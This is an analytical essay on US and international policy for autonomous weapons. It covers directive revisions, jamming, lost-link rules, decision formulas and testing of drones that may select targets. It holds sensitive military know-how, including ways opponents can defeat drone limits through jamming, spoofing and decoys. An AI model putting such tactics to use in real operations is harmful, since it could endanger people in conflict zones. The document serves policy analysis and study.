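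In 2021, a colonel in the Pentagon's counter-drone office said the directive on autonomous weapons required a human to authorise an engagement at some point in the decision cycle. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls this "simply wrong". When the Pentagon reissued the directive, the official responsible for the revision told Breaking Defense (2023) that it did not prohibit the development of any particular weapon. A person may therefore exercise the required judgment before launch, by deciding where and when to send the weapon and what it may attack.

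Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must do so again before troops receive them. They check, among other things, that the design limits attacks to the time and area the commander intends, that it takes account of risks to anyone who is not a target, and that tests include realistic enemy countermeasures. A substantial change in the software, the targets or the expected countermeasures requires a new review. In urgent cases, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review.

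Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are some operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming attacks, provided they fire only at equipment. In 2012 the exemption for defensive weapons covered only those in the same place as the people they protected. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, explains that those people could switch off a faulty weapon by hand. The 2023 text also exempts networked defences based elsewhere and supervised weapons that protect vehicles with no crew.

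Supervision of these weapons may depend on a link that an opponent can jam. The directive requires that operators be able to intervene before a supervised weapon does unacceptable damage, even after a failure, and it lists jamming among the causes of failure. A designer could meet this requirement by making the weapon stop firing when it loses contact, but an opponent could then disable the defence by jamming the link.

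The directive does not apply to unarmed vehicles, even a reconnaissance drone that sends false target reports to artillery. It also excludes munitions that an operator guides manually, such as wire-guided ones. Fibre-optic FPV drones probably belong in that category, although the directive does not mention them. Adding software that finishes the attack after the cable breaks would probably bring them under the directive. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the directive does not bind the CIA either, which was operating the RQ-170 that Iran captured.

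### How the wording on lost links changed

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles to be designed so that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", they did not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. A drone that lost contact could finish an attack on a truck its operator had already selected, but it could not choose another truck to attack if that one got away.

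The 2023 version contains no such sentence. Part of the rule remains in the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon and in the exemption of these weapons from senior review. The exemption excludes any weapon with a mode "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". A drone designed to choose its own targets after losing its link has such a mode, so it needs a review. It would have needed one in 2012 as well, because the older version required senior review for weapons that broke its rule and did not ban them outright.

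The revision therefore changed the legal position less than the missing sentence suggests, but it did remove an explicit instruction to designers to plan for a lost link. The old wording prohibited certain weapon behaviour in a particular situation, while the new wording depends on what the designers intend. A drone that starts attacking unselected targets because of a software fault would break the old rule, but under the new text it would be covered by general requirements to reduce failures and their consequences.

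Other changes tightened the limits on a drone that has lost contact. Under both versions, a weapon that cannot complete an attack within the intended time must stop or ask an operator before continuing. The 2023 text adds geographical limits and other relevant constraints. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. However, testing previously had to "ensure" that a weapon would meet these requirements and now has to provide "sufficient confidence" that it will, which Scharre calls a softer requirement.

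Suppose a drone may attack one radar truck inside a 5 km by 5 km square during the next 30 minutes, and jamming cuts its link after ten minutes. If the operator has already marked the truck, the drone can continue under either version. If the truck escapes, a semi-autonomous drone cannot pick a replacement. After 30 minutes, or outside the square, the drone has to stop because it cannot get new instructions. An opponent who knows these limits could keep the truck under cover until the time runs out.

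### The 2026 update and the Senate's draft

President Trump ordered another update on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, and required a review every year after that. No new text seems to have become public by 2 December, though the Pentagon may have issued an update without releasing it. It is therefore not known whether the update will restore the sentence about lost communications.

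The memorandum does not mention lost links, but two of its requirements conflict when an opponent jams a drone's link. The first is that military AI must be controllable, which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system and its results and to correct it when necessary. Nobody can do this for a drone that is out of contact. The second is that the government must ensure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend. This passage seems to be mainly about suppliers and their contracts, but read literally, it favours a drone that keeps working when jammed, and such a drone is harder to correct.

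Congress may set rules of its own. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes provisions in the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill that would put the directive's requirement for human judgment and its review process into law. Weapons would have to allow supervision, intervention and manual control, give operators adequate monitoring data, and record how they selected targets. Testers would have to show that the weapons work against adaptive opponents, although the Pentagon had proposed cutting the budget of the office responsible for this testing by two thirds.

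Supervision, intervention, manual control and monitoring all require contact with a drone in flight. If the law required them at every moment, no drone could lawfully attack after losing its link, but if it required only that a drone allow them while the link works, it would leave open what happens afterwards. Record-keeping is also difficult because an attack drone usually destroys its records when it explodes and cannot transmit them first if its link is down. The draft is clear, however, that no machine could decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

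The committee finished its draft on 10 June, the latest stage the Arms Control Association reports. To become law, the provisions would normally need approval by both houses of Congress and the president's signature. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology and proposed a command for robotics and autonomous systems. The Pentagon is meanwhile planning an Autonomous Warfare Command and wants it operating by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

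### International proposals

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes respect for the law of war, has called on states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects their users cannot adequately foresee. A drone that picks its route home at random from four approved corridors would be harder for an opponent to predict, but the random choice would not prevent its users from adequately foreseeing its effects.

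Such a ban would be harder to apply to a weapon like the Harpy. Its users know that it will attack radars in a certain area, but not which one or what will be next to it at the time. Losing the link can also make a weapon less predictable to its users, since they can no longer see what it has found. A predictability test done with a working link might therefore miss the conditions that matter most.

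States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2013, under a treaty that restricts certain conventional weapons. In 2023, the UN's *New Agenda for Peace* set a goal of agreeing a legally binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026. Just Security reports that government experts were still discussing a draft text, including its definitions, in 2025. In July 2026, it wrote that the main goals had not been met. The United States and Russia have opposed a new treaty, arguing that existing law is enough. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates others.

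Legal scholars have argued that existing law is enough. Schmitt and Thurnher's *Out of the loop* (2013) concludes that an outright ban on autonomous weapons would be insupportable, and that its supporters underestimate how far the law of armed conflict already controls these weapons. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* finds no requirement in current law that a person exercise judgment in selecting and attacking targets. An attack by a drone that is out of contact would still have to follow the general rules on distinguishing soldiers from civilians and taking precautions. The disagreement is over whether those rules are enough when nobody can check the target at the time of the attack.

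### Does jamming make delegation unavoidable?

The most common argument for giving drones more authority is that jamming leaves no alternative. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis published after the June memorandum, calls the link to an operator the "one critical weakness" of today's unmanned systems. If an opponent cuts it, most of them become scrap. It adds that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia is using autonomous drones in Ukraine and learning from them. In its strongest form, the argument has four steps:

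1. In a major war, an opponent can cut many drones' links.
2. A drone that loses its link is of little use unless it can choose its own targets.
3. A force that wants useful drones must therefore let them choose targets.
4. A force that does so will gain a decisive advantage over one that refuses.

The war in Ukraine is strong evidence that an opponent can cut many links, although jamming there still leaves gaps. The claim that a drone without a link is of little use is much weaker, because crews can attack under jamming in several ways without letting software choose the target.

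A fibre-optic cable keeps the operator in control of a drone despite jamming. By September 2026, most of the Ukrainian National Guard's drones were already fibre-optic models, which is evidence against the idea that jamming forces armies to delegate decisions to the drones. But cables are of little use for drones that hunt supply trucks 100 km behind the front.

Terminal guidance covers part of that gap. If the operator can mark a truck before losing the video feed, the drone needs authority only to finish the attack. This method fails if jamming starts before the drone finds a target.

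Approving targets in advance works well for bridges, fuel depots and other fixed targets, but it is less reliable for vehicles. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may now hunt for them one by one.

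At 30 km/h, a tank can travel 10 km in 20 minutes, so if the weapon's operator marked it 20 minutes before impact, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 km² in open country. If the operator marked it 30 seconds before impact, the circle covers only 0.2 km². Recognition software may be able to identify a tank, but it usually can't tell whether the tank belonged to the original formation. A larger circle is also more likely to contain other tanks, wrecks or farm machinery that resembles a tank.

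A drone can always abort its attack when it loses contact with the operator. Aborting does little harm if another cheap drone can try again in an hour, but a great deal if the target is a missile launcher about to fire. If drones always abort when they lose contact, the opponent can protect any target with a jammer.

Suppose a force plans 100 attacks in places where it expects jamming. It can approve 35 of the targets in advance because they are buildings, attack 30 with drones controlled by cable, and have an operator mark another 25 before the link fails. Only in the remaining ten attacks must the drone choose its own target or abort. The argument that jamming makes it necessary to let drones choose targets applies only to these ten. The proportions would vary greatly between campaigns, and the share of such cases would be highest for moving targets far behind the front, where the argument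 is strongest.

There is less evidence that the side that refuses to delegate will lose. CSIS writes that Russia is fielding fully autonomous systems, but also that nobody has yet fielded a drone with end-to-end onboard autonomy, though Russia is the closest. Ukraine has carried out many attacks in which operators chose the targets. Delegation also has military drawbacks. Jamming makes it more attractive but also makes some of its errors harder to catch, because a drone that selects its own targets has no pilot to reject a decoy.

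CSIS also argues for more autonomy because a single FPV attack can require three to six people to carry out. Software that reduced this number would be valuable even without jamming, so this reason doesn't support the claim that jamming makes delegation unavoidable. CSIS's own recommendation is more cautious than the four-step argument. It wants American forces to experiment with autonomy in training now and to evaluate how systems fail as they become more autonomous.

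### The case for human judgment

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, October 2026) argues against letting machines make lethal decisions in ground combat. Ramos, a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, describes a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts suggested that enemy fighters were closing in. Snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they engaged the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were Ramos's own.

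An experienced leader with working radios and air support made this mistake, which seems to weaken the case for human judgment. Ramos acknowledges that software might have helped the leader by comparing the reports and pointing out contradictions, but objects to letting it make the decision. To tell whether a figure in a window is hanging out washing or preparing to shoot, a soldier can consider behaviour and context that Ramos believes software cannot understand.

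Ramos argues that more data and computing power will not solve this problem, but one firefight is not enough to show this, and AI abilities have been changing quickly. The story is better evidence about responsibility, because Ramos knew at once that something had gone wrong and who had made the decision. By contrast, when a drone attacks the wrong people after losing its link, its commander may not learn of the mistake for days.

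The argument also permits some delegation, because Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean and in other places with little clutter. A commander who took this view might let a drone without a link choose among warships in a stretch of sea with no other traffic, but require it to abort over a town. The commander would still need to know that the area would be clear of other traffic when the drone arrived, and an opponent could send merchant ships or decoys into it.

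### Is a decision made in advance still human control?

Supporters of delegation often reply that a commander who sets a drone's limits before launch has already exercised human control. NSCAI, a commission that advised the US government on AI and national security, argued that people can be accountable for an attack without overseeing every step. In its view, a person who authorises an attack on a target or group of targets remains responsible when the machine completes the later steps.

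A gunner cannot recall a shell, just as an operator cannot recall a drone that has lost communications, but we still regard the artillery attack as a human decision. The shell lands within a minute or two at a point the gunner chose, so the situation has little time to change. A drone that searches an area for an hour, however, may meet people and vehicles the commander had no reason to expect. The commander's earlier decision gives strong human control when the commander can foresee what the drone will find, but that control weakens as the search time, the area and the range of permitted targets grow.

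Once the tanks scatter, the formation that the commander approved for attack no longer exists in the same form. According to Just Security, it is unclear whether or how the commander would be responsible if the drones then attacked single tanks in a way that breaks the law of war. A more precise order could settle this beforehand, for example by allowing attacks only while at least three tanks remain close together and requiring the drones to return otherwise. The opponent could then escape by scattering, which may be acceptable.

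The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, has published proposals to give drones a version of commander's intent, the short statement of purpose that guides soldiers when a plan breaks down. These instructions would set boundaries, limit what a drone may recognise as a target, and include rules for aborting. They would also set conditions for waiting, changing course or attacking when the drone's link or navigation is poor.

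The same source raises the question of when a drone should regain an authority it has lost. Suppose a drone may finish attacks only while it is confident of its position. Jamming removes that confidence, so the drone correctly gives up its authority to attack. A satellite signal then returns, but it could be a fake sent by the opponent. If the drone accepts it at once, the opponent can restore the drone's authority to attack while misleading it about its position. Designers could require the satellite position to agree with the camera and the inertial system for a minute first. That would make the deception harder, but an opponent could then keep the drone from ever regaining its authority by interrupting the signal every 50 seconds.

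## Choosing how much to leave to the machine

A commander who sets a drone's authority before launch doesn't know whether the link will hold or whether the software will attack the right vehicle. A short calculation shows how these uncertainties trade off and which an opponent can change.

### A calculation for delegation

Let q be the chance that the link works at the decisive moment. A person who can see the target has a chance s_h of a successful attack and a chance e_h of a wrongful strike, such as one on a civilian vehicle. The machine's chances are s_m and e_m. C is the number of successful attacks the commander would give up to avoid one wrongful strike. Aborting has a value of 0.

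If only a person may approve an attack, the drone aborts whenever the link is down, and the average flight is worth q(s_h − e_h·C). If the machine decides on every flight, the average is s_m − e_m·C. Delegation is therefore better when:

s_m − e_m·C > q(s_h − e_h·C)

This example uses invented figures of s_h = 0.8, s_m = 0.6, e_h = 0.01 and e_m = 0.05. If q is 0.9, the person succeeds on 72% of all flights and the machine on 60%. The machine also makes more wrongful strikes, so delegation is worse whatever the value of C. If q is 0.3, the person succeeds on only 24% of flights, and delegation is better if C is below (0.6 − 0.24)/(0.05 − 0.003), or about 7.7.

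An opponent can also affect the error rate. If they place decoys among civilian traffic and e_m rises to 0.15, the limit on C falls to about 2.4. (A plywood truck in an empty field would lower s_m instead, because the drone would waste its warhead without harming anyone.)

| Chance that the link works (q) | Delegation wins if C is below (e_m = 0.05) | Delegation wins if C is below (e_m = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|
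| 0.9 | Never wins | Never wins |
| 0.6 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 7.7 | 2.4 |
| 0 | 12 | 4 |

Jamming strengthens the case for delegation, while decoys weaken it. A force that measures q and e_m on a quiet training range will probably overestimate how often the link works and underestimate how often the machine makes mistakes. The first error makes the case for delegation look weaker than it is and the second makes it look stronger, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

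On many drones, a person can decide while the link works, and the machine can take over when the link fails. Under this mixed rule, q no longer affects whether the machine should have that authority. The machine only has to do better than aborting. With the original figures, that means C must be below 12. But the error rate that matters is now the rate on flights that have lost their link, and an opponent can raise it by jamming the areas where they place decoys.

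With C at 5, q at 0.9 and e_m at 0.05, a flight is worth 0.675 if only a person may decide and 0.71 under the mixed rule. If the opponent then lowers q to 0.3 and raises e_m to 0.15, the person-only rule is worth 0.225 and the mixed rule 0.12. The mixed rule, which looked slightly better in trials, is then worth little more than half as much as the person-only rule.

### What the calculation leaves out

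Aborting can be worth less than 0, for example if a missile launcher survives to fire. With the original error rates, C at 10 and q at 0.3, human approval is worth 0.21 and delegation 0.1 when aborting is worth 0. Delegation becomes the better choice if each abort does harm equal to more than about 0.16 of a success. A commander could hardly estimate that harm to within a tenth of a success, and an error of that size can reverse the answer.

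A single value of C also gives ten wrongful strikes in one morning, which a flaw shared by a whole fleet could cause, the same weight as ten spread over a year. No value of C makes an unlawful attack lawful, so a commander may compare only lawful options.

An opponent could also raise the person's error rate, e_h, without touching the link between the attack drone and its operator. In Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, Arthur Holland Michel, who wrote the UN disarmament institute's 2020 study of predictability, imagines a reconnaissance drone that wrongly rates an area as very unlikely to contain civilians because of spoofing or bad data. Soldiers who act on that rating wouldn't necessarily know it was faulty, and might not have time to check.

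### Dividing the work by phase and rank

The calculation treats an attack as one decision, but a mission involves many, and different people can make them at different times. The Defense Science Board started from this point in 2012 when it proposed a framework to replace "levels of autonomy".

The levels came from work for NASA by Thomas Sheridan, who wanted a vocabulary for how a person and a machine were sharing a task at a given moment. Military planners later treated the levels as stages of development, each harder to reach than the last. The Board thought this made designers concentrate on the computer and neglect how well it worked with its operator. When the machine met something unexpected, the force had to use extra people to compensate. Talk of levels also encouraged fears of machines with no limits. The Board answered that no system is fully autonomous, "just as there are no fully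 autonomous soldiers".

Its framework consists of three questions about each function: who needs it (the vehicle's operator, the team leader or the mission commander), when they need it (while preparing the mission, carrying it out or ending it), and what the whole system loses if the machine takes it over. The table applies the first two questions to a drone that searches for a radar truck.

| | Before launch | During the search | Afterwards |
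|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle operator | Checks the sensors and the stored map | Watches while the link works; software flies and searches | Takes over for landing if the link is back |
| Team leader | Chooses the search area | Reassigns areas if a drone drops out; software does so if the link fails | Reviews any recordings for mistakes |
| Mission commander | Sets the time limit and the permitted target | Decides about anything outside those limits; without a link, the drone leaves it alone | Decides whether to change the limits |

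The commander makes most of these decisions before launch, when jamming can't interrupt them. The Board likewise treated setting limits on delegated authority as part of the preparation phase.

The Board answered the question about losses by listing five trade-offs, two of which are especially relevant when the link fails. A plan that is optimal for expected conditions may work badly in unexpected ones. Software that saves computing time by assuming that the situation hasn't changed may keep following a plan that no longer makes sense, which an operator might notice if the link were working.

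The Board used staffing as its example of the trade-off between optimal performance and resilience. Planners had expected to keep 20 drone patrols in the air, but demand grew to 85 round-the-clock patrols, and a single patrol could need 170 people to support it. Automating the flying doesn't necessarily reduce the total work. The framework makes such drawbacks easier to spot before a force buys the system, but it has no rule for weighing them against each other.

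### Intermittent links in the Board's 2016 study

The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) named six conditions in which more autonomy is valuable. One was intermittent communication, with contested communications and underwater operations as examples. Others included decisions that must be made faster than people can make them and missions too dangerous for people. Unlike the 2012 report, the study used the narrower definition of autonomy, which excludes machines that only follow fixed rules.

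The Board wanted a vehicle to behave predictably when out of contact, whatever it encountered. It also warned that an adversary might compromise fail-safe and return-to-base modes. These two concerns conflict in any lost-link procedure.

The 2012 report described two alternatives to delegation when a link is bad: placing radio relays in advance or dropping them along the way, and using passing vehicles, ships or soldiers as relays. A US Navy laboratory had developed relays that a ground robot could drop automatically. They won an award in 2008 and went on sale, but the Board saw little sign that forces had widely adopted them. Relays are worth comparing with better targeting software because they reduce the need for it. In the earlier calculation, raising q from 0.3 to 0.6 lowers the limit on C from 7.7 to 2.7, so delegation is the better choice in far fewer cases.

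### Setting limits before launch

ICRC (2019), a paper that the Red Cross committee submitted to a group of UN experts, calls human supervision and the ability to intervene and deactivate a weapon "absolute minimum requirements". Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, list remote deactivation among the ways to reduce risk, along with geographical boundaries and limits on operating time. Jamming can disable supervision and remote deactivation. Boundaries and time limits keep working because they are stored on the vehicle, although a boundary depends on an accurate position.

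ICRC's *Autonomy artificial intelligence and robotics* explains that limits on an autonomous system's task, surroundings, time and area can make the consequences of using it more predictable. But they don't necessarily improve the balance between successes and errors. For example, a drone that flies at 20 metres per second and can examine a strip 500 metres wide covers 18 km² in 30 minutes. If the search area is 25 km², the drone has a 72% chance of passing over a target in it. If the area also has one similar-looking civilian vehicle for every 2 km², the drone passes over nine of them. If it has a 1% chance of mistaking each one for the target, the chance of at least one mistake is 8.6%.

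Halving the search time reduces the chance of a mistake to about 4.4%, but also halves the chance of finding the target. The commander would do better to choose an hour or a stretch of road with fewer civilians, which makes a mistake less likely without reducing the chance of finding the target.

An observer can learn these limits by noting where and when attacks stop. The owners can vary them between flights, provided that every version stays within an area they have checked. Restricting the drone to one type of target also reduces errors, but after enough attacks the opponent will know which vehicles it ignores and can disguise other vehicles as those.

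### Approving targets in advance

Advance approval takes staff time and, as the example of the scattered tanks showed, works poorly against moving targets. It can also create a predictable pattern before the attack drone takes off. If attacks usually come about 40 minutes after a reconnaissance drone passes over, the opponent can treat each pass as a warning and move whatever can be moved. Extra reconnaissance flights that aren't followed by attacks would make the warning less reliable, but they use up drones and crews.

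### Reducing authority as uncertainty grows

The 2016 study called for machines that can recognise when they are operating outside their design limits, including when someone is jamming or spoofing them. A commander could use this ability to withdraw a drone's authority in steps.

With the cheaper accelerometer from the earlier navigation example, the drone's position error reaches 50 metres 100 seconds after satellite navigation fails, and 500 metres after a little over five minutes. The drone might be authorised to attack an approved building until the error reaches 50 metres, and to photograph the area until it reaches 500 metres. After that, it could only carry out its fallback.

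A rule that makes a drone abandon its attack after 100 seconds of jamming prevents some attacks on the wrong building, but an opponent who works out the rule knows that jamming for that long protects the intended target. For a drone flying at 20 metres per second, that means jamming the last 2 km of the approach. An accelerometer ten times as accurate would extend the time to 316 seconds and the distance to more than 6 km, but would cost more.

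The method also depends on how well the drone can measure its own uncertainty. Position error grows fairly predictably, but recognition software can be as confident about a good decoy as about a real truck. The drone would then keep its highest level of authority when the commander most wanted it reduced.

### Brief contact windows

A vehicle can stay silent for most of a mission and make contact only at agreed times, for example when a drone climbs above a ridge or an underwater vehicle surfaces. This helps most when the decision can wait. If there are three contact windows and each has an independent 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Using 66% instead of 30% in the delegation formula lowers the limit on C from 7.7 to about 1.7. Waiting can therefore replace a good deal of delegation. But a jammer that stays on for the whole period would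 block all three windows.

Short windows also limit what the operator can see. Ten seconds at 100 kilobits per second carries 125 kilobytes, enough for a few compressed photographs but not for useful video, so software has to choose what to send. In 2016 the Defense Science Board proposed an $80 million, three-year programme to develop this ability for surveillance aircraft, with the goal of a better than 90% chance that the transmitted data would include the target information. For a strike decision, the software also needs to send any evidence against attacking. If it leaves out a photograph showing an ambulance, the operator may approve the attack without knowing the ambulance is there.

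Climbing or surfacing to communicate exposes the vehicle, and a fixed timetable lets the opponent predict when to listen or jam. The vehicle and its crew could instead derive contact times from a shared key, as in Cox's patent.

### Aborting by default

A drone that aborts whenever it loses contact avoids the wrongful strikes its software might have made. But if the probability of keeping contact, q, is 0.3, it also aborts seven flights in ten. Aborting is most wasteful for small attack drones that don't have enough battery to return.

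A force could make jamming a less reliable defence by authorising a few drones in each group to finish attacks on approved targets after losing contact. It would pick those drones at random before launch and tell friendly units which they are. The opponent would then have to hide or move the target as well as jam. The commander would still have to accept the machine's error rate for the chosen drones, since picking them at random doesn't make them more accurate.

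### One operator and several vehicles

Delegation can also let one person supervise more vehicles. In 2012 the Defense Science Board thought existing software could replace the two full-time operators of a small drone with one part-time operator responsible for several drones. A poor link reduces the number of vehicles one person can handle.

If each vehicle needs 30 seconds of attention every five minutes, an operator with a perfect link can manage at most ten. If each request for attention takes three exchanges, each with a ten-second delay, an operator who waits for every reply spends 60 seconds per request and can manage only five vehicles. The operator could help other vehicles during the delays, but would have to keep track of several half-finished decisions.

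Jamming can also interrupt every link at once. When contact returns, eight vehicles may need a decision at the same time. If the operator takes 30 seconds to catch up with each one and another 30 to decide, he or she will not get to the last vehicle for seven minutes.

The q in the delegation formula should therefore be the chance that the link works and an operator is free to use it. If the link works at 60% of decisive moments and the operator is free at half of those, q is 0.3. A commander might conclude that jamming had made delegation necessary, even though a second operator would raise q to nearly 0.6.

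People also need time to understand what happened while they were out of contact. According to the Defense Science Board's 2016 study, it is well documented that people have difficulty when they are busy with another task and suddenly have to take over a problem from automation. The study mentions airliner accidents in the 1990s in which the crew was trying to land while the flight computer was commanding a climb for another attempt. A drone operator who regains contact after ten minutes can face a similar conflict if the vehicle has changed its plan in the meantime.

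One aid is a simulation at the control station that predicts what the vehicle is doing. Operators in a DARPA robotics competition used one when the communication channel couldn't provide live updates. The Board reports that it helped them intervene more effectively, but gives no figure for the improvement. A simulation is least reliable when the vehicle has met something the model doesn't include, such as a false satellite signal. The operator would then see the drone in a plausible but wrong location.

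The Board's account supports the general concern but doesn't give values for s_h and e_h. To measure them, experimenters could vary the number of vehicles and have the same crews examine similar targets with a steady link, a delayed link and one that drops out without warning. They would need to count wrongful approvals as well as missed targets, because a crew under time pressure might keep its success rate up by checking less. A success rate of 0.8 measured with one vehicle and clear video could be much too high an estimate for an operator with eight vehicles and a link that has just come back.

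### How much unpredictability operators can accept

Varied behaviour makes a drone harder for an opponent to anticipate, but it can also hide faults from the drone's own crew. If a drone always turns left at a ridge, the operator knows something is wrong when it turns right. If it picks a side at random, a right turn could be normal variation, a broken sensor or spoofing. An operator who has the list of the drone's random choices can check whether the turn was one of them, but knowing only that the drone varies its route is not enough.

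Holland Michel (2020) asks what level of predictability is appropriate for a given use of military AI, and how to guarantee it. The answer is unlikely to be the same for every use of a machine. Summarising the institute's findings in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021) explain that predictability is neither static nor universally measurable, and depends partly on the surroundings and on how well the users understand the system. A drone that its designers can predict on a test range may therefore surprise a new crew when it is jammed in a town.

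They also judged that weapons able to carry out every step of a mission autonomously were probably not technically feasible, militarily desirable or legally permissible. The technical part of that judgment now looks weaker, because Ukrainian investigators have reported that a drone selected its own target in Zaporizhzhia. Their preference for limited autonomy in specific tasks and conditions doesn't depend on the technical part.

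A machine can also be unpredictable without making a mistake. *Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) defines predictability as how well one can say what an AI system will do, whether the outcome is correct or incorrect. For example, a drone might correctly identify an enemy radar and attack it just as friendly troops reach it. The commander would still have needed to know when the attack would come.

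Blanchard and colleagues argue that the Red Cross committee's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons has no obvious threshold, because predictability is a matter of degree. They also argue against judging predictability in isolation, since a highly unpredictable component may be acceptable if it has little effect. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which deals with AI in general, similarly notes that full predictability is not always necessary or practical. The Lieber Institute's *Implications of Emergent Behavior for Ethical AI Principles for Defense* adds that where communications are degraded, being unable to fully predict a complex system can be both a strength and a vulnerability.

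This suggests varying the parts of a drone's behaviour that can surprise its own side with little harm, such as its route or hour of departure, and keeping its rules about targets fixed. But a drone that searches for its own targets will meet different vehicles on different routes, so choosing a route at random can also change what it attacks. Random routes are easier to accept when a person has already chosen the target.

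### Testing behaviour that varies

As with lost-link fallbacks, every variation requires more testing. To be 95% confident that a drone makes wrongful strikes on fewer than 1% of flights, testers need 299 trials in a row without a wrongful strike. A drone with four search patterns, three heights and five responses to a lost link has 60 combinations, and testing each to the same standard takes 17,940 trials.

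Testers could pick combinations at random and run only 299 trials, but the result would apply only to the average error rate across all combinations. An average of 1% could come from 59 combinations that never go wrong and one that goes wrong 60% of the time. If that one combination includes a particular response to a lost link, an opponent with a jammer can make it come up more often than it did in testing.

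The 2016 study recommended exploring thousands of cases in simulation, then checking in real trials that the vehicle behaved as the model predicted, especially at the extremes of its performance. It also recommended that the tests include what an adversary might do. This approach is much cheaper than flying every case, but it can't reveal a problem that the simulation leaves out. UNIDIR (2021), describing its study of data problems in autonomous systems, warns that these systems will have failures that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate".

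The Board also suggested an onboard simulator that tries out each command and checks the result against a set of rules before the vehicle carries it out. Testers could then concentrate on the rules and the program that enforces them. The drone could vary its behaviour freely within those limits without testers having to approve every combination. But if the drone has accepted a false position, the simulator may approve a flight that looks safe on the map and actually crosses a forbidden area.

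Thorough testing also produces records that would help an opponent. The Board warned that test data reveal a great deal about a system's capabilities and that its owners must keep them from adversaries. For a drone that varies its behaviour, the records would list all 60 combinations and how often each one failed. An opponent who obtained them still couldn't predict the drone's next random choice, but would know which combinations failed most often and which failures to try to provoke.
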